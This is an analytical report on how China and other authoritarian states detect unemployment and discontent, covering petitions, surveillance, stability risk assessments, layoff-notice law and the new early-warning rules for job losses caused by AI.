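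To save money during across-the-board federal budget cuts, BLS ended its count of layoffs by cause in 2013, about a decade before employers began to mention generative AI. A 1988 law still requires larger employers to notify their state before mass layoffs, but anyone who wants a national total has to combine the states' records. China has expanded its tracking and collects monthly reports from monitored firms. Neither the US records nor China's reports would detect slow hiring.

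### Concealment or better measurement

Many people in China and abroad thought the bureau stopped publishing the youth rate in 2023 to hide it. Yuchen Li's *Why is China hiding its youth unemployment rate?* (2023) suggests the aim may have been to pacify a disillusioned generation. The timing supports this, because the rate had just set a record and the bureau announced the suspension on the same day as disappointing economic figures, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China stops releasing youth unemployment data as economic figures disappoint* (2023). The bureau gave no date for resuming. Until then it had published more data each year, and in 2023 it had begun to break down unemployment by level of education, according to FAU's *New Statistics amid Youth Employment Crisis?*.

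According to *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate* (Cheng Si, 2023), the bureau explained the suspension by saying that the public disagreed about whether to count students who look for work before graduating, and that longer schooling might call for a wider definition of youth. Both are real questions, but the bureau could have kept publishing the old rate while it studied them.

The new definition itself is easier to defend. Kang argued that the old rate mixed students looking for part-time work with people who had left education and needed to earn a living. A government that wants to direct help to the second group has good reason to count them separately. The bureau also seems to have changed its questionnaire, since its 2025 survey outline includes a question on full-time student status and the 2023 outline does not. The bureau has published the new rate even at its highs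 of 18.9 per cent in 2025 and 2026, which counts against the idea that it wanted only a flattering number.

The strongest remaining evidence of concealment is the lack of earlier figures calculated by the new method. Economists told Bloomberg in *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) that the December figure was hard to assess without them. The new method, the season and a better job market could each have contributed to the fall from 21.3 to 14.9 per cent, by unknown amounts. Since Kang could give average numbers of students for 2023, the bureau could probably have recalculated that year's rates without students. Zhang Xi sees the dispute over youth unemployment as largely about openness, and thinks the bureau could settle it by letting more researchers use the survey's individual records.

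The suspension looks like concealment, but the redefinition seems a defensible improvement with drawbacks. The new rate is harder to compare with other countries' rates, which normally count students looking for work as unemployed. It also gives a poorer early warning of protest, because final-year students are among the first to find that jobs are scarce, and they are still together on campus. Their difficulties used to show up in the spring figures but now appear only in July.

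Officials need not wait until July, because the survey collects far more than the bureau publishes. The 2025 questions cover why people are not looking for work, whether they want a job, and whether they have searched for one in the past month and the past three months. The bureau could use the one-month answers to calculate a rate closer to the ILO's standard. It could also estimate each month how many young people have given up looking for work, and compare towns with villages. The 2026 survey rules call for the urban unemployment rate and similar figures to be published monthly, and other results yearly. In 2023 the public had no participation rate, which would show how many people were leaving the labour force, and no regional breakdown of unemployment.

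Officials have long had this advantage. The national labour survey began in 2005, but according to Mangmang the government did not start publishing the surveyed urban rate until 2018. Even the full records, however, would not show officials how the jobless feel, because the interviewers ask about households, education, work and job searches, but not about the government.

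## How authoritarian governments learn of discontent

An authoritarian government cannot learn how the jobless feel just by asking them, because people who fear punishment hide their anger. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem the dictator's dilemma in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about their discontent, which gives the ruler more reason to feel insecure.

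### Why public support is hard to read

In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist ruler, spoke to a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. People jeered him, although crowds in the same square had cheered him in 1968. He was executed four days later.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, use this case to introduce a mathematical model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither the ruler nor the opposition knows which. A popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular one receives it with probability q, which rises with repression because more people pretend. If p is the chance that the ruler was popular to begin with, the chance that a ruler with public support really is popular is

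p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q).

Suppose a ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, and a popular ruler always draws a cheering crowd. Under mild repression, an unpopular ruler draws one 25 per cent of the time, so a cheering crowd raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 73 per cent. Under harsh repression, an unpopular ruler draws one 90 per cent of the time, so a cheering crowd raises that chance only to 43 per cent, and the ruler learns almost nothing.

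The ruler must then choose whether to call out the security forces. In the model this always works, but the ruler loses some of the value of holding power, and it may be unnecessary. Doing nothing avoids that loss, but an unpopular ruler falls if the opposition acts. Suppose q is 0.5, so a cheered ruler has a 57 per cent chance of being popular, and calling out the forces would take away half the value of holding power. The ruler does better to do nothing and risk being unpopular. If opponents think a 43 per cent chance of success is worth the effort, they will challenge the ruler, who will lose power 43 per cent of the time.

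Harsher repression makes it cheaper to call out the security forces, since they are already on the payroll. Gehlbach and colleagues therefore conclude that the most repressive rulers will use force as a precaution, whatever the crowds do, and that moderately repressive rulers are more likely to be caught unprepared. Elections that a ruler manages but does not fully rig can ease the dilemma, because a victory discourages the opposition. In the version published in 2026, they add that such elections may let a ruler be more repressive.

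The model is purely theoretical, and it leaves out the private sources of information on which real governments spend heavily.

### Informants, internal reports and complaints

In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov describes how communist governments gathered reports from the party, from state security, and from "internal journalism", in which state reporters wrote confidential accounts for leaders. He studied these sources for about 15 years, reading documents that officials in Bulgaria and China had written for one another and interviewing nearly 100 people.

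Dimitrov distinguishes information that a government extracts, mainly through surveillance, from information that people volunteer, mainly through complaints. Surveillance is hard to interpret because people who suspect they are being watched may pretend to be loyal. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that complaints are more reliable because people who ask for a job, a flat or their unpaid wages have no reason to hide what they want. People seldom complain about politics, which is much riskier.

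Communist officials worried when complaints fell. In Eastern Europe, people complained less as the regimes neared collapse, and officials took this as a sign that the public no longer expected help. In CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), the interviewer recalls an anecdote from Dimitrov's book about a regional administrator in Bulgaria who received very few complaints and reasoned that either the government had solved people's problems or people no longer trusted it. Xi Zhongxun, the father of China's current leader, likewise held that more complaints meant more trust. Dimitrov concludes that complaints and protests move in opposite directions. He also found that Chinese people complained less than people in the other communist countries he studied, which on this reasoning should worry Beijing.

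Officials trusted opinion polls less. When Bulgarian polls showed 90 to 92 per cent agreement with official policy, the pollsters told the leaders, who already knew, that this could not be true. The leaders paid more attention to the small share who admitted to disagreeing. Dimitrov is similarly sceptical of polls in which 95 per cent of Chinese people approve of the central government, but finds the gradual decline in declared support for lower levels of government more credible.

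The Bulgarian regime fell even though it knew in detail by the 1980s how unpopular it was. A weak economy left it little money to meet people's demands, and people were no longer frightened enough for a few arrests to silence them. In both Eastern Europe and China, new laws allowing bankruptcy and unemployment had also alarmed urban workers who had never expected to lose their jobs. Matovski (2024), in a review of Martin K. Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information*, notes that Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, even knew about the plot to remove him. The plotters found the courage to act after reading security reports on public discontent.

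Dimitrov's findings weaken Wintrobe's claim that dictators cannot know what people think, but his evidence comes mainly from archives that opened after regimes fell. He had to gather the Chinese documents from libraries in the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China, and nobody outside the Chinese government can check what its leaders read today.

### How a workplace grievance reaches officials in China

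If a company in a Chinese city replaces most of its call-centre staff with software and still owes them two months' pay, the workers can go to the labour authorities, to arbitration, or to a petition office, which receives letters and visits from people with complaints against officials or requests for help. National rules limit a group to five representatives and normally give the responsible department 60 days to deal with the case. The petition office rarely settles complaints itself, but passes them to the department or local government concerned, which may be the one the workers blame.

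Officials may hear of a dispute before anyone petitions. Chinese cities divide neighbourhoods into grids, usually of a few hundred households, and assign each a grid worker who visits residents and reports problems. Dalian's 2016 standard for local governance centres requires them to extend their work into each grid and household and pass on residents' demands promptly. According to *Stability maintenance at the grassroots* (Benney, 2013), stability maintenance offices relied on their own networks of informers and volunteers, and each office generally had five to ten staff, many on transfer from other jobs.

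If the workers complain online, local propaganda and internet offices may find their posts with software that searches for keywords and flags sudden increases in attention. The offices can also have the posts removed, so the government may learn of the grievance without anyone else hearing of it.

Local officials then report to their superiors. A provincial regulation printed in Hubei Daily (2024) requires public order authorities to analyse social stability regularly, propose responses, oversee grid management and appraise the work of lower levels. Local leaders may press the company to pay, find money elsewhere, warn the organisers or wait. Benney found that the central government set targets for resolving conflicts but gave few instructions on how to meet them, so methods varied from place to place.

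Benney also examined 65 mostly small disputes that these offices helped handle, and suggests that the offices can be a practical way to settle conflicts in a country where officials have turned away from the courts. The cases came from the Chinese media, so they probably include more successes than failures.

People who have lost a job can use this system more easily than people who have never had one. The call-centre workers can name a company and a sum of money, but a graduate who has never had a job has no claim to file. Officials may learn of the graduate's grievance only from a conversation with a grid worker or a post online.

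### Assessing the risk before a project begins

Chinese officials also have to predict discontent. They do this through social stability risk assessments, which review whether a planned project or policy could provoke unrest. According to the legal scholar Lin Hongchao, the practice began in 2005 in Suining, a city in Sichuan. In 2012 the central party and government offices issued national guidance on assessing major decisions.

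In the same year, the National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency, set out the procedure for large investment projects. The developer consults residents, lists what might anger them, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, and proposes remedies. An assessor chosen by the local government then checks this work, using public notices, questionnaires, visits or hearings. The assessor gives the project one of three grades after considering whether it is lawful, reasonable and feasible, and whether the authorities could control any trouble.

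| Grade | Expected public reaction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Most people object and feel especially strongly; a large mass incident is possible | No approval |
| Medium risk | Some people object strongly; conflict is possible | No approval |
| Low risk | Most people understand and support the project; a few object | Approval possible if there are reliable safeguards |

Local governments adapted the procedure. Chongqing's rules for investment projects required an assessment if, for example, a project would take more than 35 hectares of farmland or displace more than 500 people, or if it had already led to large group petitions. Caixin's *Jiangsu Requires Local Gov'ts to Consider 'Social Stability' in Project Approvals* (2012) reported that Jiangsu province introduced its requirement as protests against industrial pollution increased.

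Assessors have a strong reason to find a low risk, because even a medium grade blocks the project. Many also depend on those who want the project to go ahead. Under Zibo's 2020 rules on land requisition, for example, the township where the land lies carries out the assessment, while its superiors in the district government are applying for the land. Assessors who conceal the facts face punishment under the planning agency's rules, but only if someone discovers the concealment. Zhong and Zhang (2023) found that assessment was still not professional enough nationwide, though Jiangsu had made more progress.

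Lin objects instead that the system can make officials avoid lawful and useful decisions for fear of angering someone. He still thinks assessments could make government more democratic if officials consulted the public early, while a project was still an idea. Zhang, Worden and Xu (2022), in *Social stability risk assessment and economic competitiveness in China*, compared policies in 31 provinces and found that those focused on officials' performance were associated with weaker economic competitiveness, although such a comparison cannot establish the cause.

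The planning agency's rules apply to investment projects, so they do not cover a company that dismisses its clerks without building anything. Some local rules also cover company restructuring, and since 2025 Chinese policy has called for separate assessments of how many jobs a planned use of AI could eliminate.

### Why local officials hide trouble

Under China's "one-vote veto", failure to maintain stability cancels out success on everything else, so an official who meets every economic target can still lose a promotion over one serious protest. Zou and Chen (2016) reported for Xinhua, the state news agency, that national rules hold local leaders responsible for several major mass incidents in a short time or a single exceptionally serious one. Penalties range from criticism and a summons for a formal talk to the one-vote veto and dismissal.

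The rule gives officials a reason to settle complaints. Gui, Yin and Nie (2020), in *Interest articulation, social stability and public governance*, accept that most officials try to protect people's interests. But officials also gain if their superiors never hear about the complaints. Some local governments intercept petitioners on their way to Beijing, delete complaints from the register or detain the people who made them. As a result, Beijing may see fewer petitions from the places where officials fear them most.

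Other officials pay people to drop their complaints. Gui and colleagues model a project that harms every resident equally, where a petition is more likely to succeed if more people join it. Suppose each resident loses 1,000 yuan, and petitioning would cost them between nothing and 400 yuan in time and trouble, depending on the person. If everyone else is petitioning, a resident for whom it costs 400 yuan will accept 600 to drop out. The others then have less chance of success and will settle for less. By paying one small group at a time, officials spend an average of 300 yuan per resident, compared with 800 if they paid everyone at once. The petitions stop, but residents are still 700 yuan worse off on average.

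Gui and colleagues call the discontent that remains after a payment "silent anger", and warn that people who were paid can start petitioning again when others do. The officials' superiors would probably not expect this, because the case is recorded as settled. Payments can also produce false alarms. Once people learn that officials will pay to avoid a petition, some threaten one for profit, and a few have become professional petitioners. This qualifies Dimitrov's view that complaints are honest, at least where officials pay for silence.

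Officials have also used new technology to hide trouble. In 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from rural banks in Henan province planned to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them from travelling by turning the health codes on the protesters' phones red, a signal meant for people at risk of spreading covid.

The central government has some ways to check on local officials. Campante and colleagues found that during the export slowdown, it replaced party secretaries most often where there were more strikes than economic conditions would predict. To do this, it needed information about strikes that the secretaries had failed to suppress.

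### Russia's single-industry towns

Russia has hundreds of towns, many of them founded around Soviet factories, that depend on one employer or a few linked ones. When the main plant stops, most households lose income at the same time and know whom to blame, much as in Liaoyang.

Pikalyovo, a town of about 20,000 people east of St Petersburg, had three connected plants that shut down after their owners fell out over supplies and prices. In May 2009 residents forced their way into a meeting at the town hall, and on 2 June they blocked a federal highway for several hours to demand their unpaid wages. Two days later Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, arrived with television cameras. He scolded the owners, told them to pay the wages that day and made the businessman Oleg Deripaska sign a supply contract. The plants had been idle for months, but Moscow acted only after the blockade. The quick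 result also gave people in other towns a reason to block roads, just as payments in China encourage people to threaten to petition.

In 2014 the Russian government sorted more than 300 single-industry towns into three classes: in the most difficult position, at risk of getting worse, and stable. The criteria include the state of the main employer, local unemployment, and residents' view of conditions in the town. The government gauges residents' view through opinion polls by the Federal Protective Service, the agency that guards the president.

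The service answers to the president and not to regional governors, so it has less reason than they do to hide bad news. Residents may still be wary of a pollster from a security agency, but they can more safely give an honest answer about local living conditions than about the president. Bulgarians complained more freely about housing than about the party for the same reason. The classification should also identify a declining town before its residents block a road, whereas an official in China who waits for petitions learns of a problem only when people are angry enough to complain.

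### Unrest and purchases of facial recognition

Chinese police have invested heavily in facial-recognition software. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether local unrest leads police to buy more of it, and whether the software then reduces unrest. They took records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted automatically from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

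When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, prefectures' purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, in the following quarter. The average prefecture had 2.4 events and signed 1.7 such contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to events more than preparing for them.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether unrest itself led police to buy more software, since fast growth or some other local change might have caused both the unrest and the spending. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or poor visibility affect whether anyone protests nearby, but they should not otherwise affect what software the police buy. A statistical procedure selected the most useful predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Unrest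 predicted from the weather raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather can also damage the local economy, but allowing for output and government revenue made little difference to the results.

The effect of the software on unrest is harder to measure. Police buy the most where there is the most unrest, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that the software causes protests. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that favours unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more facial recognition. They found that each additional standard deviation of past purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

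Software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. This suggests that the effect came from police use rather than from a more modern local government. Police forces that bought the software also hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest. The second test's basic result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it reaches the usual 5 per cent level in some versions with more controls. Although the weather was random, the decision to buy the software was not. Unrest was also measured from news reports, so part of the apparent fall would be a fall in reporting if police with better surveillance also became better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues cite research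 showing that censors did not generally target local unrest, and they found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event. This is a reasonable defence for 2014 to 2020, but a weaker one for 2026, when censors deleted most of the Douyin protest posts that Freedom House checked.

### Does more surveillance bring better knowledge?

Facial recognition can reduce unrest by identifying people who have already protested or by frightening others into staying at home. It raises the chance of being punished for taking part without changing the grievance. Fewer protests therefore do not prove that the police know more about discontent, and the government could know less about how angry people are.

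Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that software that predicts who is dangerous must set a threshold for suspicion, and that any threshold produces errors. They imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will find nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in every 1,000 people flagged is a threat. Officials can investigate everyone flagged, which wastes effort and angers the innocent, or ignore most of the warnings.

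Better software reduces these errors, but Anastasopoulos and Lian think two other problems will persist. People learn what attracts official attention and change their words, routes and apps. Local officials report too little trouble when Beijing wants calm, and too much when it wants vigilance. Leaders may trust the resulting figures more because a computer produced them.

Their arithmetic applies to finding dangerous individuals. A government does not need to identify anybody if it only wants to know whether anger is rising among unemployed graduates in one city. If the share of false alarms stayed the same, an increase in warnings would still be evidence of rising anger. Their other two objections, evasion and distorted reports, matter more here because they would change the share of errors in ways that leaders could not see.

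Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that the technology works well for confirming the identity of a known suspect in a controlled setting. This is consistent with the results of Beraja and colleagues, who measured unrest, not the accuracy of predictions. Such systems probably help rulers punish protesters more than they help them predict who will protest next.

China's practice also suggests that cameras cannot replace informants. Dimitrov says that China had more secret informants than East Germany, which is commonly believed to have had the densest network. Chinese police still recruit informants because cameras and social media monitoring record what people do and write but often leave their intentions unclear. An informant can tell the police, for example, whether a joke about the party was meant seriously.

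In November 2022, after almost three years of strict covid controls, people in several Chinese cities protested with blank sheets of paper, and some called for political change. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, while the police tracked down some of the participants. Dimitrov thinks the leadership should have known very well by then what people wanted. Until the archives open, researchers may not know whether it lacked the information or disregarded it.

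## China's early-warning system for mass unemployment and its extension to AI

Chinese officials can learn about job losses far more easily than about public anger, because employers have to report job losses. Labour offices collect monthly figures from selected firms and receive notice of large layoffs, and they have orders to compare both with phone, rail and social insurance data. If many people could lose work at once, officials call it a "large-scale unemployment risk", which local governments must prevent or contain. In October 2026 the government ordered officials to extend these arrangements to job losses from AI.

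At a meeting on 31 July 2019, the State Council, China's cabinet, decided to set up an early-warning mechanism for large-scale layoffs. Economic growth had just had its weakest quarter in at least 27 years, according to China Daily's *System to give warning of large-scale layoffs* (2019). The surveyed unemployment rate was stable at 5.1 per cent, so leaders were preparing for layoffs that had not yet happened.

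### Monthly reports from firms

Some cities were already monitoring employers. In a December 2015 notice, the labour bureau of Chongqing, a municipality in south-west China, merged two surveys of employers and told its districts to have 3,000 firms report every month from January 2016. The bureau limited the number of manufacturers and set minimum numbers for shops, transport, finance and other services. It did not require any district to include more than six software and information technology firms, or the 15 rural counties to include any.

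Each firm counts its employees on the 20th of the month. It reports how many people resigned and how many it dismissed, and forecasts its headcount for the following month. If the headcount has fallen, the firm chooses up to three reasons from a list of 14, which includes a lack of orders, rising labour costs and "major technical innovation".

The form can therefore capture some of the jobs that technology removes, but only roughly. The bureau defines technical innovation as a major improvement in production, such as a new process or machine part, so a firm that replaces bookkeepers with software might choose another reason. The form also groups front-line office staff with ordinary production workers. A firm whose headcount has not fallen gives no reason, even if it has replaced 20 clerks with 20 engineers.

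Firms also report on the form how many people they hired, how many of those were new graduates, and how many workers they will need next month. Chongqing's officials could therefore see a slowdown in graduate hiring at the listed firms, which layoff records would not show.

Districts send the figures by the 30th and their analysis by the 5th of the next month. A report of a dismissal on 20 January would reach the city's analysts about two weeks later, while a dismissal on 21 January would fall into the next reporting period and take about six weeks. Districts must explain any sharp change to the city's employment bureau. This helps the city investigate, but it may also give district officials a reason to prefer steady figures, much as penalties for protests give them a reason to hide petitions.

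### Notice of large layoffs

Layoff notices should give an earlier warning, because firms have to file them before anyone loses a job. Article 41 of the Labour Contract Law applies when a firm needs to cut at least 20 people, or at least 10 per cent of its staff. The firm must explain the situation to the union or all its employees 30 days beforehand, listen to their views and report its plan to the labour office. The labour bureau of Pingdingshan, a coal-mining city in Henan province, reproduces the article in its filing guide for employers.

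The law allows such layoffs on four grounds: restructuring in bankruptcy, serious business difficulties, a change in production, technology or operations, and other major changes in economic circumstances. A firm that cites new technology must first try to change workers' contracts, for example by moving them to other posts.

Recent recruits have the least protection. Firms should give priority to keeping sole earners with dependants and people who have long or open-ended contracts. Severance is one month's pay for each year of service, according to a 2022 guide for employers from Ningguo, a city in Anhui province. Someone who has worked for five months gets half a month's pay.

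Courts enforce the duty to report. In *六省市经济性裁员案调研报告* (2018), the labour lawyer Hu Yanlai examined 175 first-instance judgments on layoffs, issued between 2014 and 2017 in six of China's richest cities and provinces. Courts found the dismissal unlawful in 61 of them, in 27 cases mainly because the employer had not reported its plan. The judgments came from an online database that may be incomplete, and disputes that reach court are probably not typical.

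Hu also describes labour offices that avoid acknowledging the layoff reports they receive. The offices have no power to approve a layoff, so a firm could sue if they rejected its plan, but accepting every plan would make dismissals easy. If an office doesn't acknowledge a report, the warning may never enter the system.

Courts have little experience with layoffs caused by technology. Of the 85 cases in Hu's sample that rested on one of the legal grounds, 60 concerned serious business difficulties and only three concerned major technical innovation.

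### Ninety jobs in six batches

Suppose a firm with 600 employees wants to replace 90 customer-service staff with software. If it dismisses them all at once, it cuts 15 per cent of its staff and must give notice. It could instead dismiss 15 people a month for six months. Each batch would be fewer than 20 people and less than 3 per cent of the remaining staff, so none would reach either threshold.

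Chinese law does not settle whether the firm can avoid giving notice in this way, because Article 41 sets no period over which to add up dismissals. In *裁减2人也要报告政府合适吗?*, Hu complains that the law has no rule for calculating the numbers and percentages. One result is that a Shanghai firm with 11 employees had to go through the whole procedure to dismiss two people, because they were more than 10 per cent of its staff, whereas the firm of 600 can dismiss 15 people without it.

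Local officials have sometimes interpreted the threshold in the firm's favour. Ningguo's labour bureau applies it to cuts of 20 people or 10 per cent "at one time". A 2004 letter from the labour ministry, written before the present law, also referred to layoffs made at one time. On this reading, none of the six batches reaches the threshold.

Workers dismissed in batches of fewer than 20 would have a reasonable argument that Article 41 still applies. The article covers firms that *need* to cut 20 people or more, and a firm that has already decided to remove 90 posts arguably needs to cut 90 people, however it spreads the dismissals. To win, the workers would probably have to prove that a single plan existed. Article 41 neither requires courts to combine the batches nor prohibits them from doing so.

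British law is clearer, requiring an employer that proposes at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days to consult staff collectively, according to *Government consults on collective redundancy thresholds* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Two monthly batches of 15 would exceed that threshold. To stay below it, the employer would have to space the batches about three months apart, so removing the 90 posts would take about 15 months.

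In 2014 the labour ministry tried to close a different gap. Chinese employers can make separation agreements with individual workers instead of carrying out a formal layoff, as the law firm Seyfarth's *Lay Off the Lay Offs!* (2015) explains. The ministry's draft layoff rules would have required a firm with grounds for a layoff to give 30 days' notice if it reached such agreements with 20 or more people. The ministry wanted to soften the effect of mass departures on workers and society. The draft also had no rule for counting batches of departures together, and it seems never to have taken effect. It would have replaced layoff rules from 1994, which officials in Ningguo and in Cangyuan, a county in Yunnan, were still citing in 2022 and 2023.

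A firm that avoids notice still needs a legal ground for dismissing each worker, and arbitrators and courts have ruled against some employers that cited AI.

Other sources might still reveal the losses. A Chongqing firm on the monitoring list would report a headcount of 585, then 570, and so on. But the form reserves "economic layoffs" for people dismissed at one time, and its category of normal terminations includes both dismissals by the firm and mutual agreements, so the firm could truthfully report all 90 departures as normal terminations. Social insurance records are harder to avoid, because the firm stops paying contributions for anyone who leaves, but they would show the losses only afterwards, and officials would lose the 30 days' warning.

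### From warning to response

The State Council set out most of the mechanism in Document 28, issued on 13 December 2019. The document treats unemployment as a matter for local leaders and, if people protest, as a public order problem.

Under Item 24, officials are to track jobs in the regions, groups, industries and firms that matter most, and compare the results with data on mobile phones, rail travel, social insurance payments and recruitment. The State Council did not explain what each source is for. Phone and rail data could presumably show migrant workers going home in large numbers, which the urban unemployment rate does not. Recruitment data could show employers advertising fewer jobs.

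Several departments then assess the situation together. The State Council's Document 28 sets no number of lost jobs at which a risk becomes "large-scale", so officials must decide for themselves. This allows them to act early on a small but angry dispute, and also to avoid declaring a problem for which their superiors might blame them.

Item 22 makes governments at county level and above responsible for keeping employment stable and for handling large-scale unemployment risks. Chongqing divided up the work in a 2020 task list and set targets of at least 600,000 new urban jobs that year and a surveyed unemployment rate of about 5.5 per cent.

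Item 23 allows local governments to set up reserve funds for sudden, large-scale unemployment if they have the means. Poor areas that lose a major employer probably need such a fund most and can least afford one.

Item 25, on protest, requires local governments to respond immediately to mass incidents caused by large-scale unemployment and stop them from growing. They may take temporary measures, as long as these are lawful and take account of other groups who need jobs. The item does not specify the measures or mention the police. A city could presumably pay overdue wages or create temporary posts.

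The system also covers what the public hears about job losses. Under item 26, officials are to publicise the government's employment policies, encourage a "correct" view of work, monitor public opinion, correct false reports and take the lead in releasing information.

Two other items are meant to prevent mass unemployment. Under item 17, departments whose projects or campaigns close firms must tell the labour office, and must prepare a response if many people could lose their jobs. Under item 4, officials encourage firms to negotiate lower pay, shorter hours or rotating shifts instead of dismissing people. These arrangements can save jobs, but the unemployment rate does not reflect the hardship they cause.

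### A city's layoff procedure

In 2021, Pingdingshan's labour bureau turned these duties into a procedure for layoffs. Labour officials work with the health insurance office, the unions and whichever department supervises the firm. If the firm is bankrupt, the court joins them.

Before any layoff, officials watch the monthly monitoring data, labour disputes, wage payments, social insurance contributions and the balance of the unemployment insurance fund. At the first sign of a layoff they start an emergency plan, contact the firm and try to keep its employees calm. Disputes and late wages are probably better warnings of protest than a falling headcount, because Chinese workers protest mostly over money they are owed.

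When a firm announces a layoff, officials check that it has a legal ground, is keeping the workers who have priority and has promised to offer the dismissed workers jobs first if it recruits again within six months. They then help it write the plan. The firm must present the plan at a staff meeting 30 days ahead, keep a signed attendance list and ask the meeting to approve it, although Article 41 requires only that the firm listen to staff. Officials also explain loans and other help at a meeting with the dismissed workers.

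Afterwards they register the workers as unemployed, process their benefits and help them catch up on any social insurance contributions the firm failed to pay.

Ningguo's guide gives employers much of the work of preventing protest. Under the guide, a firm should predict what might anger its workers, such as severance lower than it has paid before, or old claims for overtime. It should prepare an emergency plan, pay attention to employees' state of mind and calm those most upset. If a mass incident seems possible, it should quickly tell the labour office and the union.

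These procedures suit an employer that admits it is cutting jobs. They would do little for the 90 customer-service workers who leave in small groups, unless some of them complained. They would do nothing for graduates the firm would otherwise have hired.

### How AI entered the system

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is a plan to spread AI through the economy. It aims for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but its passage on jobs contains no numbers.

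Translators disagree about what that passage requires officials to do. In the version published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, officials are to use AI to assess employment risk. Sheehan translates the same Chinese phrase as an order to assess the employment risks of AI applications. The October 2026 opinion supports Sheehan's reading, because the phrase there refers to assessing AI's effect on jobs.

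Sheehan at first thought these assessments were a vague idea that nobody would carry out. But a couple of months after the plan, a standards body completed a national standard with guidance on assessing generative AI's effect on employment. The guidance is very general, and firms do not have to follow it.

Hunan province also included the assessments in its AI plan in October 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. But Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under the national planning agency, wrote in a November 2025 article translated by Geopolitechs that systems to monitor, assess and warn of job losses from AI were not yet well established.

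In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy document on AI and employment. In June the State Council issued its employment plan for 2026 to 2030, whose "bottom line" is avoiding large-scale unemployment. Under items 30 to 32, officials are to monitor the regions, industries, groups and times of year at most risk, and improve a system that warns of AI's risks to employment and responds to them. They are also to be cautious about any policy that would clearly reduce employment. Reserve funds remain optional, as they were in 2019.

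Unlike the previous five-year plan, the plan has no numerical target for new urban jobs by 2030, according to The Next Web's *New five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority*. Officials still set an annual target. Dropping the five-year target probably matters little for measuring the risk, because the number of new jobs does not show how many were lost.

Bloomberg, cited by The Next Web, reported that the authorities plan to monitor the labour market using industrial electricity consumption, social insurance records and mobile payments. The published plan calls only for a better monitoring network and more data sharing. Social insurance records have been listed as a source since 2019, so electricity and payments would be the new ones. Electricity data might reveal an idle factory, but an office that replaces its clerks with software may use about as much electricity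 as before, though payment data could show that the clerks are spending less.

Some specialists doubt that such job policies can achieve much by themselves. *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan* (Huang, 2026) quotes Nie Riming of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, who called the measures comprehensive but said employment is "ultimately a growth issue". Nie also said that about 70 per cent of unemployed young people in China are university graduates. A warning system built around layoffs is poorly suited to detecting unemployment among graduates.

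### The October 2026 opinion

The General Office of the State Council published an opinion on AI and employment on 23 October 2026, addressed to every province and ministry. Such opinions give policy instructions but are not laws. This one sets out 18 tasks in six areas, including job creation, training and social security, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Five of the tasks relate most directly to early warning.

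Under item 6, which aims to slow job losses, officials should promote AI first in dangerous work and where labour is short, and be careful about how far and how fast it spreads in labour-intensive industries. They should also encourage firms introducing AI on a large scale to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs. The General Office did not fix the length of this period or make it compulsory, so the firm of 600 could replace its 90 workers without one.

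Item 7 creates the AI employment risk assessment. If a project needs official review before entering a market and could cause heavy job losses, the reviewers must assess the risk to employment at the same time. Robotaxis, which angered taxi drivers in Wuhan in 2024, would probably fall under this rule because they need permission to operate. Officials are to assess all other AI projects "in light of actual conditions", which leaves them wide discretion. A firm that installs customer-service software normally needs no permission, so it could easily escape assessment.

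A project can go ahead even if the assessment result is bad. Unlike the rules for social stability risk assessments, item 7 has no grades and does not require reviewers to reject any project. It requires government departments to arrange help for workers who have to change jobs. The assessment is therefore more a way to prepare for job losses than to prevent them, although reviewers might use a bad result to ask for a slower rollout.

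In *AI技术过度应用如何冲击就业*, the legal commentators Chen and Ni (2026) argue that officials still need to decide which projects to assess, what data to use, what should trigger action and how firms should correct problems. They propose assessments before large AI projects in labour-intensive industries such as customer service and logistics, followed by regular checks. Their proposal would cover the firm of 600 if officials judged 90 posts to be large-scale. Chen and Ni also want firms to record the net change in jobs, and warn against assuming that a project is better simply because it keeps more people.

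Under item 16, departments are to share data on AI and employment and build models to monitor particular regions and industries. Under item 17, they are to run a special survey of where firms use AI, which jobs it creates or replaces, and which skills employers want. The survey could fill a large gap, because headcount figures alone don't show why a firm has cut jobs. Its value will depend on whether firms answer honestly. They may be reluctant to tell the government that they are replacing people with AI, because courts have ruled against employers for doing so.

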